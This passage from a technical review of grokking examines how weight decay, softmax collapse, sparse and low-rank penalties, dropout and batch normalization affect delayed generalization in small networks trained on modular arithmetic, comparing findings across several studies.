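The law fits the sweep of λ fairly well. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.0, the delay between memorization and generalization fell about twelvefold, from roughly 12,100 steps to 1,000. The total number of steps to generalization fell only sixfold because it includes the steps needed to memorize. The fit is worse for the learning rate. With λ fixed at 1, cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 should have made generalization take about ten times as long, but it took 57 times as long.

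The formula's predictions of the delay in individual runs were off by 35% on average over 60 runs, and they were too high in 57 of them. The formula also needs the norm after generalization as an input. It can therefore estimate when a network will generalize, if it does, but it cannot explain why the low-norm solution is the one that generalizes.

### Why too much decay stops learning

Under AdamW, the step size determines the upper limit on λ. AdamW divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so the loss can move a weight by at most about η per step. Weight decay shrinks the weight by ηλ times its size. The two balance when the weight's size is 1/λ, which is 1 for λ = 1 and 0.2 for λ = 5. Most weights stay well below 1/λ because their gradients keep changing sign and the steps partly cancel.

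A network needs large enough logits to fit its training answers, and halving every weight in a three-layer network without biases cuts the logits to an eighth. If the weight decay coefficient λ is too large, the weights will be too small to fit the data.

The ceiling depends on λ but not on the learning rate. This agrees with two sets of runs in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* that had the same product ηλ = 0.002. All five runs with η = 0.002 and λ = 1 generalized, but only 3 of the 10 with η = 0.001 and λ = 2 did.

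Plain gradient descent failed at λ = 1 because it does not rescale the gradients, so the weight decay term can exceed the loss gradient from the first step. A recommended value of λ is therefore of little use unless the optimizer is also specified.

### Softmax collapse

Without weight decay, training can come to a halt for a purely numerical reason. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this softmax collapse, after softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities. It happens in stages:

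1. The network fits all its training answers. From then on, multiplying all the logits by the same factor lowers the loss without changing any answer.
2. A simple way to enlarge the logits is to enlarge the weights without changing their direction. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, the updates soon pointed largely that way. In the output layer, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction reached 0.9, where 1 means that the two are identical.
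3. The logits grow. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit, measured relative to the largest, and adds up the results. The right answer contributes 1 to this sum, and an answer whose logit is 20 lower contributes about 0.000000002.
4. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven digits, so adding such a small number to 1 gives exactly 1. Once every wrong answer trails by about 16 or more, the wrong answers vanish from the sum.
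5. The computed probability of the right answer is then exactly 1, and the loss is exactly 0. The gradient for the right answer is also zero, so the example has almost no further effect on the weights.

Weight decay prevents the collapse by limiting the growth in the second stage.

Prieto and colleagues tested this account by training networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped when the collapse set in. Accuracy rose further when they computed the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic, and less far in 16-bit. Setting the gradient for the right answer to zero stopped generalization in much the same way. When they trained on only 40% of the addition table, the collapse came before test accuracy improved at all, and 64-bit arithmetic was not enough to help.

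They then replaced e^x in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, equal to x + 1 when x is positive and 1/(1 − x) when it is negative. With this function, called StableMax, a network generalized from the same 40% of the table without weight decay, even as its norm rose substantially. Weight decay is therefore not necessary for this task. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rounding errors, though, because StableMax also changes how quickly the loss falls as the logits grow.

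Prieto and colleagues' second remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of each gradient that is parallel to the current weights. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no memorizing phase. By contrast, plain gradient descent with weight decay first followed the same path as without decay, lowering the training loss while the test loss rose, and only later turned toward solutions that generalize.

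⊥Grad uses no weight decay, but it keeps the weight norm close to its starting value, because a small step at right angles to the weights hardly changes their length. The experiment shows that a network can generalize without shrinking its weights, but it leaves open whether letting them grow would do harm.

The collapse requires a loss that keeps falling as the logits grow. Squared error rises again once the outputs overshoot their targets, which may explain why several teams have seen shallow networks generalize late when trained with squared error and no regularizer. Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in the same settings, so the choice of loss does not fully explain the result.

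### Delays without weight decay

Kumar and colleagues explain late generalization in shallow networks as a lazy-to-rich transition, with the same two phases as in Lyu and colleagues' theory. The network first fits the data with nearly fixed features (the quantities its inner layers compute from the input) and only later learns new ones. Generalization comes late if the initial features match the rule poorly and change slowly.

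In Lyu and colleagues' theory, weight decay causes the switch between the phases, but Kumar and colleagues showed that with squared error the switch can happen without any regularizer. Prieto and colleagues agree that lazy training is an important part of the delay, but argue that networks trained with cross-entropy often need a regularizer to leave it, because softmax collapse would otherwise stop their learning first.

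In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) proved that a delay can occur at λ = 0 in a very small model. One input is the correct label, +1 or −1, multiplied by a small number ε. The other d inputs are pure noise. The model's output is u × v × (the first input) plus a weighted sum of the noise inputs, and training minimizes the squared error.

The noise weights quickly fit most of the training labels through chance correlations. The product uv grows slowly because a weak input produces a small gradient. Test accuracy stays low until the first input outweighs the noise. For n examples and d noise inputs, the delay is proportional to 1/(2ε(1 − d/n)). With 400 examples and 360 noise inputs, this expression equals 500 units of training time for ε = 0.01 and 50 for ε = 0.1.

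Weight decay works against the rule in this model. With ε = 0.01, the first input alone reproduces the label only if uv is 100. This requires u and v to be about 10 each, for a combined squared norm of 200. According to the theory, weight decay above about λ = 0.00017 would keep test accuracy below 95% forever, and smaller amounts would lengthen the delay.

The model generalizes without decay only because 360 noise inputs cannot fit 400 labels exactly, so some training error remains and increases uv. With more noise inputs than examples, the noise weights can fit every label and the model stays near chance. Most neural networks have far more weights than they need to fit their data, so the proof doesn't imply that they would generalize without decay.

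A delay in generalization without weight decay may not involve a change of solution. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) found such a delay in a linear model. An output counted as correct once its squared error fell below a fixed threshold. The training and test errors both fell smoothly, but the test error fell more slowly and crossed the threshold later. The sudden rise in accuracy came from the threshold rather than from a sudden change in the model. The delay was longest when the number of input features was close to the number of training examples.

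Thilak and colleagues proposed another route to late generalization without decay, the slingshot, in which training alternates between stable periods and bursts of instability. Nanda and colleagues induced slingshots in a one-layer transformer by lowering the precision of the loss calculation, which makes many gradients round to zero. They suspected that optimizers such as Adam become unstable when gradients differ greatly in size. Prieto and colleagues suggest that the bursts may prevent complete softmax collapse, which would explain why they sometimes lead to generalization. Slingshots are not necessary, though, because one-layer transformers also generalized without them.

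Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, reported generalization with no weight decay and a rising weight norm, and argued that this refutes explanations based on efficient, low-norm circuits. Their evidence is narrower than that claim because the networks learned by distillation, meaning they were trained to match the output probabilities of a teacher network. The teacher had already generalized on addition or subtraction modulo 113, and the new networks learned the same operation modulo 107.

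Networks trained with a teacher generalized from as little as 20% of the table without weight decay. When there was no teacher, networks trained on 30% of the table using Adam with no decay failed to generalize in 15,000 steps, although those trained using AdamW with λ = 1 succeeded. A teacher that has solved a closely related task gives the network information about the rule that the training answers alone do not contain.

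A rising norm is also weak evidence against the circuit efficiency explanation, which is based on the norms two circuits need to give equally confident answers. Without weight decay, a network can keep raising its confidence by enlarging its weights, whichever solution it has found.

### Holding the norm fixed

None of these studies shows whether a large norm delays generalization or merely accompanies the delay. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* tested this by controlling the norm. The first networks had one hidden layer and learned addition modulo 59 from 40% of the addition table. With ordinary weight decay, they generalized when the norm had fallen to about 54.6. In new runs, the researchers let the networks memorize the training data, then held the norm at a chosen level by multiplying all the weights by a common factor after every step.

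| Norm held at | Relative to 54.6 | Median step of generalization |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks generalized at every one of these norm levels, so they did not need to reach a particular norm, but they took much longer at higher norms. Over most of the range, raising the norm by 10% of the 54.6 baseline roughly doubled the time to generalize. If training had stopped at 20,000 steps, it would have looked as if no network could generalize at the highest level.

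Rescaling the weights after every step cancels the shrinkage from weight decay, since both multiply all the weights by a single factor. Networks trained this way generalized even though weight decay was effectively off, which suggests that in this setting decay matters through its effect on the weight norm. Changing the norm once, then training without further rescaling, had little effect because the norm soon drifted back.

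The experiment also separates the effect of the norm from that of decay strength, mainly through the runs that held the norm high. Those runs had delays that no amount of decay could have caused, because decay only lowers the norm. The runs that held the norm low are less informative, since this had the same effect as stronger decay. The learning rate mattered less than the norm. Increasing it eightfold made generalization about 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast, depending on the norm.

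For p = 31, networks held at 0.85 times their usual norm memorized the training pairs but did not generalize within the time allowed. At the highest norms, the delay grew more slowly than the exponential trend.

The effect also depended on the network's design. In a transformer with layer normalization, which rescales the network's internal values to a standard size, the overall norm of the weights is a poor guide to the size of the outputs. Fixing the norm of one group of weights at a time changed the timing by at most a factor of about two. In a similar transformer without layer normalization, the median time rose from 718 steps at 0.85 times the usual norm to 73,966 steps at 1.15 times.

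This is the strongest evidence that the norm itself affects timing, although it comes from small networks on modular addition, and its lead author also led the work on the delay law. It is compatible with the counterexamples, because networks can still generalize while their norm rises. On this evidence, a high norm usually slows generalization unless something else, such as a teacher, speeds it up.

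On these arithmetic tasks, weight decay with AdamW is sufficient to reach the general solution within a certain range of λ, but not necessary. The range depends on the optimizer, the network and the amount of data. Most of the evidence is about how quickly networks reach the general solution. Weight decay can also affect which solution they reach, because without it, a network trained with cross-entropy in 32-bit arithmetic may undergo softmax collapse before it finds the rule, and further training may then achieve very little.

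## Penalties for sparse and low-rank weights

Weight decay favors solutions with a small sum of squared weights, which suits some rules better than others. Researchers can instead choose a penalty that matches another property they expect the rule to have. An ℓ1 penalty favors sparse weights, most of which are zero, while a nuclear-norm penalty favors low-rank weight matrices, which combine only a few simple patterns.

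### What the two penalties favor

Suppose a model has two weights and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example has inputs (2, 1) and answer 2, so any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit it. Of these, (0.8, 0.4) has the smallest sum of squares, and (1, 0) has the smallest ℓ1 norm. If the true rule is to copy the first input, the ℓ1 penalty leads to the right model and the squared penalty to a wrong one. If the true weights are 0.8 and 0.4, the squared penalty leads to the right model and the ℓ1 penalty to a wrong one.

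The nuclear norm applies the same idea to whole matrices. The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of patterns, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row and scaling the result by a strength called a singular value. The matrix's rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, so penalizing it drives weak patterns to zero, much as an ℓ1 penalty does with small weights.

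Take a 2 × 2 matrix with 1 and 1 in the top row, 1 at the bottom left, and a missing entry at the bottom right:

| Missing entry | Sum of squares | ℓ1 norm | Nuclear norm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.24 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 2.06 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The squared and ℓ1 penalties are both lowest when the missing entry is 0. The nuclear norm is lowest when the entry is 1, which makes the two rows identical. That matrix has rank 1 but contains no zeros, so a low-rank matrix need not be sparse.

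### The delay under a general penalty

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, proved a result that covers all these penalties. Training minimizes the loss plus β times a penalty, using plain gradient descent with step size α. (These are the λ and η of the earlier sections.) If β is small, training has the same two phases as with weak weight decay: a quick fit to the data, then a slow drift toward the solution with the lowest penalty among those that fit. The formula for the length of the second phase is

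delay = D² / (α × β × ε)

where D is the distance the weights still have to travel and ε sets how close the penalty must come to its lowest value. Halving either α or β doubles the delay. The delay law for weight decay has the same dependence on the product of learning rate and strength.

The theorem requires α and β to be small, and the loss to be steep enough near the starting weights for the model to fit the data without moving far. The formula is safest read as an upper limit, because the derivation Notsawo and colleagues give for a closely related method shows that this many steps are enough, but not that fewer would fail. Their experiments provide the evidence that delays grow in proportion to 1/(αβ).

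The theorem guarantees only that the penalty ends up near its minimum, and it does not involve unseen data. The model therefore generalizes only if the solution with the lowest penalty is the true rule. Whether it is depends on the task, the penalty and the number of training examples.

### A sparse rule

In one of Notsawo and colleagues' main examples, the rule to be learned is a weighted sum of 100 inputs in which only 5 weights are nonzero. The model is also a weighted sum and trains on 30 examples, so infinitely many settings of its 100 weights fit the data perfectly.

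Gradient descent first reaches a solution that spreads small weights over all the inputs. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.00001, the ℓ1 penalty then pulls each weight toward zero by one millionth per step, while the training loss cancels any change that would worsen the fit. An unwanted weight of 0.1 so takes about 100,000 steps to disappear. In the experiment, the training error fell to about 0.000001 early on, but the learned weights matched the true ones only much later.

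To isolate the effect of the penalty, the researchers also ran a variant in which they moved the weights after every update to the nearest setting that fitted all 30 examples exactly. The training error was zero after one step, so only the penalty could drive further change, but the model still generalized late.

A smaller β lengthens the delay but makes the final solution more accurate, because the remaining error is proportional to αβ. A large β leaves the error stuck at a poor value or keeps the model from fitting the data. With too few examples, the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm is not the true one, and training converges to a wrong solution.

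Weight decay alone cannot recover this rule, however long training continues. It produces a weight vector that is a linear combination of the 30 training inputs, so it misses any part of the true weights outside their span. With random inputs, the missing part averages 70% of the squared length of the true weight vector.

The test error can still fall sharply under weight decay, which makes the failure easy to overlook. When Notsawo and colleagues started from large weights, the model's outputs and errors were large too. Weight decay later shrank the weights, and the test error dropped abruptly. It levelled off far above zero, as a logarithmic plot shows, but on a linear scale the curve looks like grokking. The drop occurs even with far too few examples for any method to find the rule. Notsawo and colleagues call this "grokking without understanding", a phrase from Levi and colleagues' work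 on linear models.

### A low-rank rule

The same researchers tested the nuclear norm on a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 2. They gave the model 70 of the 100 entries, and it had to fill in the rest. A rank-2 matrix of this size has only 36 free numbers, so 70 entries can be enough to determine it.

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.0001, the model soon fitted the known entries. The penalty then lowered all the singular values by roughly αβ per step. The smallest reached zero first, then the next smallest, until the nuclear norm matched that of the true matrix and the model predicted the missing entries correctly. An ℓ1 penalty worked here only when the matrix was also extremely sparse, as the 2 × 2 example would suggest.

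In both tasks, the researchers chose a penalty to match a property they had built into the rule. The results show how much a good match helps, but not how to choose a penalty when the rule is unknown.

### Depth in place of a penalty

Notsawo and colleagues also recovered the sparse rule with no explicit penalty, by replacing each weight with a product of several trained numbers, which amounts to adding layers. The deeper model can represent exactly the same functions, but gradient descent takes a different path through them.

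When a weight is the product of two factors a and b, a small gradient step changes it by an amount roughly proportional to a² + b². This sum is 2 when both factors are 1 and 0.0002 when both are 0.01, so the larger weight changes 10,000 times as fast for the same gradient. If all the factors start small, a few weights can grow large and fit the data while the rest stay near zero. Notsawo and colleagues suggest that this favors sparse solutions but do not prove it.

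The delay was far shorter with two factors per weight than in the single-layer model with an ℓ1 penalty, and it disappeared with three or four factors. Deeper models reached a lower test error with the same number of examples, but they took longer to train. Their error fell in sudden steps separated by long plateaus. The starting values had to be small, but not so small that the weights barely changed.

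Depth also changes the effect of weight decay. If a weight w is the product of two factors a and b, the smallest possible value of a² + b² is 2|w|, so penalizing the squared factors amounts to an ℓ1 penalty on w, much as in the networks that Lyu and colleagues studied. This is why the deeper models here generalized late when trained with weight decay from large initial weights, while the single-layer model never did.

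### Conflicting results for ℓ1

Notsawo and colleagues then trained a multilayer perceptron, a network of ordinary neuron layers without attention, on modular addition. Penalties on the ℓ1 norm, the squared weights and the nuclear norm all led to late generalization, and the delay was longer when αβ was smaller. With the ℓ1 penalty, the ℓ2 norm rose after memorization even though the network generalized, so a falling ℓ2 norm is not a reliable sign of generalization when training penalizes something else.

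Nanda and colleagues had earlier found the opposite for ℓ1. They replaced weight decay with an ℓ1 penalty in their transformer, trying three penalty strengths with three random starts each, and none of the nine runs generalized.

| | Nanda and colleagues | Notsawo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One-layer transformer | Perceptron with one hidden layer |
| Task | Addition modulo 113 | Addition modulo 97 |
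| Training data | 30% of the table, about 3,830 pairs | 40% of the table, about 3,760 pairs |
| Optimizer | AdamW | Adam |
| ℓ1 penalty | Part of the loss | Part of the loss |
| Outcome | No run generalized | Late generalization |

Adam and AdamW rescale gradients in a way that could distort the effect of an ℓ1 penalty. This can't explain why the two results differ, because it would happen in both experiments. AdamW keeps weight decay separate from the loss, but both teams added the ℓ1 penalty to the loss, so the optimizer rescales the combined gradient. Once the training loss has almost no gradient left, the optimizer scales up what remains, and the penalty can move a weight by nearly a full step even if λ is tiny.

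The strength of the penalty may matter much more. Nanda and colleagues used λ = 1, 10 and 100. A network with all its weights at zero gives each of the 113 answers equal probability, so its loss is 4.73 and its penalty is zero. If the penalty was the plain sum of the absolute weights, then at λ = 1 a network that fits the data could beat this total only with an ℓ1 norm below 4.73. That is far too small for a transformer with over 200,000 weights to tell 113 answers apart. The best solution would be to set every weight to zero, and the failure would show only that the penalty was too strong.

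However, the penalty may have been an average over the weights. In that case, λ = 1 would amount to about 0.000004 per weight, close to the 0.000005 that Lin and Wang used for an ℓ1 penalty on a different task. An overly strong penalty would then be a much less likely explanation, at least for the runs at λ = 1.

Nanda and colleagues offer another explanation, which they label as speculation. An ℓ1 penalty favors networks with few nonzero weights, whereas the Fourier algorithm needs weights that follow a wave across all the input numbers. A wave over 113 numbers has about 9.6 times the ℓ1 norm of a single nonzero weight with the same ℓ2 norm. The ℓ1 penalty would therefore penalize the Fourier algorithm relatively heavily, while weight decay penalizes both patterns equally.

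Notsawo and colleagues' perceptron generalized despite this extra penalty, so the penalty does not always prevent generalization. It could still matter more in a transformer, which has to combine its inputs through attention. Notsawo and colleagues also did not report which method of addition their perceptron learned, so it may not have used the Fourier algorithm.

Prieto and colleagues propose a third explanation, based on softmax collapse. The collapse results from weights growing in proportion to their size. Weight decay also shrinks weights in proportion to their size, but an ℓ1 penalty pulls equally on all nonzero weights. If the weights grow by 0.1% per step, a weight of 2 gains 0.002 and a weight of 0.02 gains 0.00002. An ℓ1 penalty that easily stops the small weight from growing can be too weak to stop the large one, so the collapse might still occur.

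Prieto and colleagues did not test this argument, and they say only that an ℓ1 penalty "can sometimes be insufficient". The argument fits poorly with Nanda and colleagues' runs if the penalty in those runs was a plain sum, because its pull would then have been extremely strong.

The two results do not directly contradict each other, because no one has trained both networks on the same data with the same range of ℓ1 strengths. In Nanda and colleagues' runs, ℓ1 failed at three widely spaced settings, but this does not show that it always fails in transformers. The perceptron result shows that an ℓ1 penalty can lead to the general solution on modular addition, although it is less clear that ℓ1 is ever better than weight decay there.

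### Low-rank penalties in transformers

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, approached low rank through compression. They measured a network's complexity by how compactly they could store it without losing much accuracy. Complexity rose as regularized networks memorized and fell as they generalized, but it stayed high in unregularized networks.

They also proposed a regularizer that penalizes spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a matrix's strength is spread over its singular values. The entropy is 0.69 if a matrix has two nonzero singular values of equal size, and 0 if it has only one. Scaling a matrix doesn't change its entropy, so a network can't reduce this penalty just by shrinking all its weights, as it can with the nuclear norm.

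*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026) gives a different reason why scale matters. Attention compares vectors called queries and keys, which the network computes with two weight matrices. Many recent transformers rescale the queries and keys to a standard size before comparing them, so multiplying either matrix by a constant has no effect on the output. Weight decay can therefore shrink these matrices without simplifying what they compute.

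Li's alternative, low-rank decay, subtracts the same amount from every singular value. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 2 and 0.1. Weight decay of 5% reduces them to 1.9 and 0.095, so the first is still 20 times the second. Subtracting 0.05 from each instead leaves 1.95 and 0.05, a ratio of 39, and a second subtraction reduces the smaller value to zero. The penalty can keep lowering the matrix's rank after the training loss has almost stopped changing the matrix.

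Finding the singular values at every step would be slow, so Li approximates the subtraction with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Each round changes a singular value s of the rescaled matrix to s(3 − s²)/2, and the subtraction is uniform only once all of these values are close to 1. A value of 0.5 reaches 0.98 after three rounds, but a value of 0.01 reaches only about 0.08 after five. The weakest patterns therefore shrink more slowly than they would with exact subtraction.

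Li tested low-rank decay on addition modulo 97 with a two-layer transformer. When trained on 40% of the table, the network with low-rank decay passed 95% test accuracy within 3,000 steps, while one with ordinary weight decay stayed below 50%. The stable rank of the query and key matrices (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value) fell from about 35 to about 3 in the first 500 steps with low-rank decay, and stayed near 25 with weight decay. Low-rank decay also worked over a wider range of strengths and data fractions than weight decay.

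The comparison probably understates what weight decay can do. Li tried values of λ only up to 0.05, whereas every successful run in the earlier sweep on addition modulo 97 used 0.1 or more. At a learning rate of 0.001, λ = 0.05 would take about 14,000 steps to halve the weights, but the comparison ran for only 3,000. The earlier sweep used different networks and a different data fraction, but a fair test would still need stronger weight decay and longer runs.

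Weight decay can also affect these matrices indirectly. When a matrix's scale has no effect on the output, shrinking the matrix makes each later update change its direction more, as Li acknowledges. The results are preliminary, and the experiments were not repeated from different random starts. The early fall in rank also does not prove that low rank caused the network to generalize.

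## Dropout, batch normalization and flat minima

The penalties described so far act directly on the weights, while other regularizers change the conditions under which the network computes its outputs. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, batch normalization rescales each neuron's output, and sharpness-aware minimization trains the network to keep its loss low when the weights change slightly.

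### Why dropout favors shared computation

At each training step, dropout sets each neuron's output to zero with a fixed probability q, the dropout rate. It multiplies the remaining outputs by 1/(1 − q) to keep the average total the same. After training, the network uses all its neurons.

Suppose the correct output for some example is 1 and the dropout rate is 0.5. If a single neuron supplies the whole output, the network produces either 2 or 0, each half the time. If 100 neurons supply 0.01 each, the output still averages 1, but its standard deviation is 0.1. With squared error, dropout in the last hidden layer raises the average loss by q/(1 − q) times the sum of the neurons' squared contributions, where q is the dropout rate. The increase is 1 for the single neuron and 0.01 for the 100 neurons.

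Dropout therefore penalizes any answer that depends on few neurons, including one that comes from a rule. Harwani built a four-neuron rule network and a memorizing network by hand. Both use exactly one neuron per input, so dropout would harm them equally. But splitting every neuron into 100 weaker copies as backups takes only 400 neurons for the rule network, compared with 50,000 for a network that memorizes 500 examples. A real network can save neurons by storing many answers across the same ones, but the answers then interfere with each other.

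A network that has learned a rule can contain such backups even if it never trained with dropout. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, trained a network with 256 hidden neurons on addition modulo 53, using weight decay, and applied dropout only when testing it. Around epoch 1,000, when test accuracy had begun to rise, even low dropout rates changed the predictions. By about epoch 1,500, the network had generalized. Dropout rates below 0.2 then had little effect on its test accuracy, and serious damage began at around 0.5.

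This shows that the rule the network eventually learned is robust to dropout, but it doesn't show that memorized answers are fragile. Before the network generalized, its test accuracy was close to zero at every dropout rate, so dropout could hardly lower it. Measuring training accuracy under dropout in the memorizing phase would test whether memorized answers are fragile.

### Early tests with random labels

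Researchers first studied dropout and memorization by training image classifiers on random labels, which leave no rule to learn. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) found that suitably tuned regularizers such as dropout made networks fit noise less well without harming generalization on real data. It also concluded that networks tend to learn simple patterns first.

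*Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (2017), however, reports that networks with a dropout rate of 0.5 on their fully connected layers could still fit random labels on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes). The two findings are compatible, since dropout can make memorizing harder without preventing it, and the first finding depends on tuning.

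Neither result shows whether a network learns a rule or memorizes answers when both are possible. With purely random labels, there is no rule to learn, so the network can only memorize the labels or fail to fit them.

### Dropout and grokking

A network can learn modular addition either by memorizing examples or by finding an algorithm. Liu and colleagues added dropout to a transformer learning addition modulo 53. With a high enough dropout rate, the network generalized in under 1,000 steps and the grokking delay disappeared. They attribute this to a general principle that methods for preventing overfitting in the layers after the input representation also make networks generalize sooner.

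Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout in their one-layer transformer. They applied it to the 512 neurons at rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with three random starts each. All runs at 0.2 and 0.5 generalized, but they list no run at 0.8 among the networks that generalized. Accuracy on unseen pairs was about 99.6% at 0.2 and above 99.95% at 0.5.

The networks trained at a rate of 0.2 had test losses between 0.20 and 0.45, which is high for so few errors. If only 0.4% of the answers were wrong, the average loss on those answers must have been roughly 50 or more, so the networks gave the right answers almost no probability. Errors this confident are plausible without weight decay to limit the logits.

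Nanda and colleagues also note that networks with dropout seemed to take much longer to generalize than those with weight decay. This doesn't contradict the speedup that Liu and colleagues found, because they compared training with and without dropout rather than dropout with weight decay.

Nanda's team speculate that dropout, like weight decay and unlike an ℓ1 penalty, encourages the network to spread its computation over many neurons. The networks they trained with dropout were harder to interpret than those trained with weight decay.

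Dropout also removed the delay on a task from physics. In *Grokking in the Ising Model*, Hutchison and Yevick (2025) trained networks to sort 8 × 8 grids of +1s and −1s, which represent the magnetic spins of atoms, into four energy ranges. A grid's energy depends on how many neighboring spins agree. They multiplied the initial weights by 7 to produce a delay. With weight decay and no dropout, test accuracy stayed near 55% for thousands of epochs and eventually reached about 83%. With neither, it stayed at 55%.

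They then widened the four hidden layers to 144 neurons each and added dropout after each layer. A rate of 0.04, which switches off about six neurons per layer at each step, was enough to make the network generalize earlier and suppress the delay. Above about 0.05, dropout also slowed the fitting of the training data, and training and test accuracy rose together. At these rates, the delay was shorter partly because memorization was slower.

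In Hutchison and Yevick's experiments, many neurons became inactive during grokking in networks trained without dropout, leaving a sparse network, while the number of significant neurons stayed roughly constant in networks trained with dropout. Networks can thus generalize on this task by becoming sparse, but dropout appears to prevent this sparsity without preventing generalization.

### Separating the rule from memorized errors

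It is normally hard to tell whether a network follows the rule or has memorized the answers, because both give the same output on every training example. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, made the two differ by corrupting some of the training answers. On a corrupted example, a network gives the true answer if it follows the rule and the false one if it memorizes.

Their main network had one hidden layer of 500 neurons, each of which squared its input, and it learned addition modulo 97 with squared-error loss. In the central experiment, they trained it on half the addition table, about 4,700 pairs, after replacing 35% of the labels (about 1,650) with random numbers. The test labels were all correct.

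| Weight decay (λ) | Training accuracy, counting false labels as correct | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| 5 | Between 70% and 90% | Near 100% |
| 15 | About 65% | Near 100% |
| 20 | Falls to chance | Reaches 100%, then falls to chance |

Without any explicit regularizer, the network learned the rule and also memorized more than a thousand corrupted examples that broke it. At λ = 15, it gave the true answer on nearly all the corrupted examples, so its training accuracy was about 65%, the share of labels that were correct. These networks first fitted all the labels, including the false ones, and then training accuracy dropped suddenly as they unlearned the false ones. At λ = 20, the weights kept shrinking after the network had generalized, until it lost the rule as well. This collapse occurred only with adaptive optimizers such as Adam and with activation functions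 like squaring.

#### Finding the memorizing neurons

Doshi and colleagues sorted the neurons by how closely their weights resembled a wave. Their measure, the inverse participation ratio (IPR), comes from physics. A Fourier transform first splits a neuron's weights into components with strengths u₁, u₂ and so on. Then

IPR = (sum of u⁴) / (sum of u²)²

If n components share the strength equally, the IPR is 1/n, so it is 1 for a single component, 0.2 for five and about 0.01 for all 97. The researchers averaged the IPR over each neuron's three sets of weights, two for the input numbers and one for the answers.

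In the unregularized network, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high IPR and one with low. To find out what each group did, the researchers deleted neurons one at a time:

- Starting from the lowest IPR, accuracy on the corrupted labels fell steadily, while accuracy on the test pairs and the correctly labeled training pairs stayed high.
- Starting from the highest IPR, test accuracy fell, while the network went on reproducing the corrupted labels.

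The wave-like neurons therefore implemented the rule, and most of the others stored the exceptions. But with little or no weight decay, the low-IPR neurons also cancel some unwanted terms in the output of the wave-like neurons, so deleting them can raise the loss even when the answers stay correct.

The competition is visible in the logits on corrupted examples, which had two peaks, one at the false label and one at the true answer. Without regularization, the peak at the false label was higher. At λ = 5 the two peaks were about equal, and at λ = 15 the one at the false label was far lower.

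Removing the wave-like neurons at λ = 5 raised accuracy on the corrupted labels, which confirmed that the network still stored many exceptions even though they no longer showed up in its outputs.

#### How the regularizers differ

Weight decay and dropout both shifted the whole distribution of neurons toward a high inverse participation ratio (IPR). When either was strong enough for the network to ignore the false labels, almost no memorizing neurons remained and nearly all 500 neurons were periodic.

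Doshi and colleagues attribute this effect of dropout to redundancy. Their exact solution for addition modulo 97 needs 49 frequencies, so a network with 500 neurons can assign about ten neurons to each frequency, and losing a few barely affects the rule. The same neurons would have to store about 1,650 exceptions, more than three per neuron, which leaves little room for redundant copies. At very high dropout rates, too few neurons remain active for the network to fit the data at all.

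Batch normalization works differently. It standardizes each neuron's output over the current batch of training examples, then applies a scale γ and a shift that the network learns:

new output = γ × (output − batch mean) / batch standard deviation + shift

Doshi and colleagues compared networks with and without batch normalization when 20% of the training labels were false and the training set was 65% of the table. The distribution of IPR was much the same in both, and the memorizing neurons remained even in networks that fit none of the false labels. However, the scale parameter γ was strongly correlated with IPR, so batch normalization had reduced the output of the memorizing neurons and amplified that of the wave-like ones. The effect resembles deleting the memorizing neurons, except that the false labels are still stored in the weights.

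Part of the benefit comes from training in small batches, which adds noise to the updates. Smaller batches alone made networks ignore more of the false labels. Layer normalization, which standardizes across neurons instead of across examples, was also associated with some improvement, but the researchers did not find the same link between a neuron's scale and its IPR.

#### Where dropout stops helping

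The results for weight decay carried over to other networks much better than those for dropout:

| Network | Weight decay | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, squared activation | Can remove all memorized errors | Can remove all memorized errors |
| One hidden layer, ReLU | Similar, but needs more decay | Fails to fit the data even at moderate rates |
| Three-layer ReLU network | Can remove all memorized errors | At a rate of 0.05, fails to fit the data in most settings |
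| One-layer transformer | Can remove all memorized errors | No benefit above a rate of 0.1 |
| Four-layer ReLU network on MNIST | Can remove all memorized errors | Lowers both training and test accuracy |

Doshi and colleagues do not know why the three-layer network is so sensitive to dropout. Their transformer result seems to conflict with Nanda and colleagues' successful runs at dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5, but those runs had no false labels, used cross-entropy and lasted up to 40,000 epochs. Doshi and colleagues trained their transformers with weight decay for only 3,000 steps. If the dropout runs were equally short, they may have ended before the network could generalize.

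Training on false labels is useful for exposing memorization, but ignoring unusual labels helps only when they are errors. A regularizer cannot distinguish an error from a real exception to a rule, so the pressure that makes a network ignore false labels could also make it forget exceptions.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

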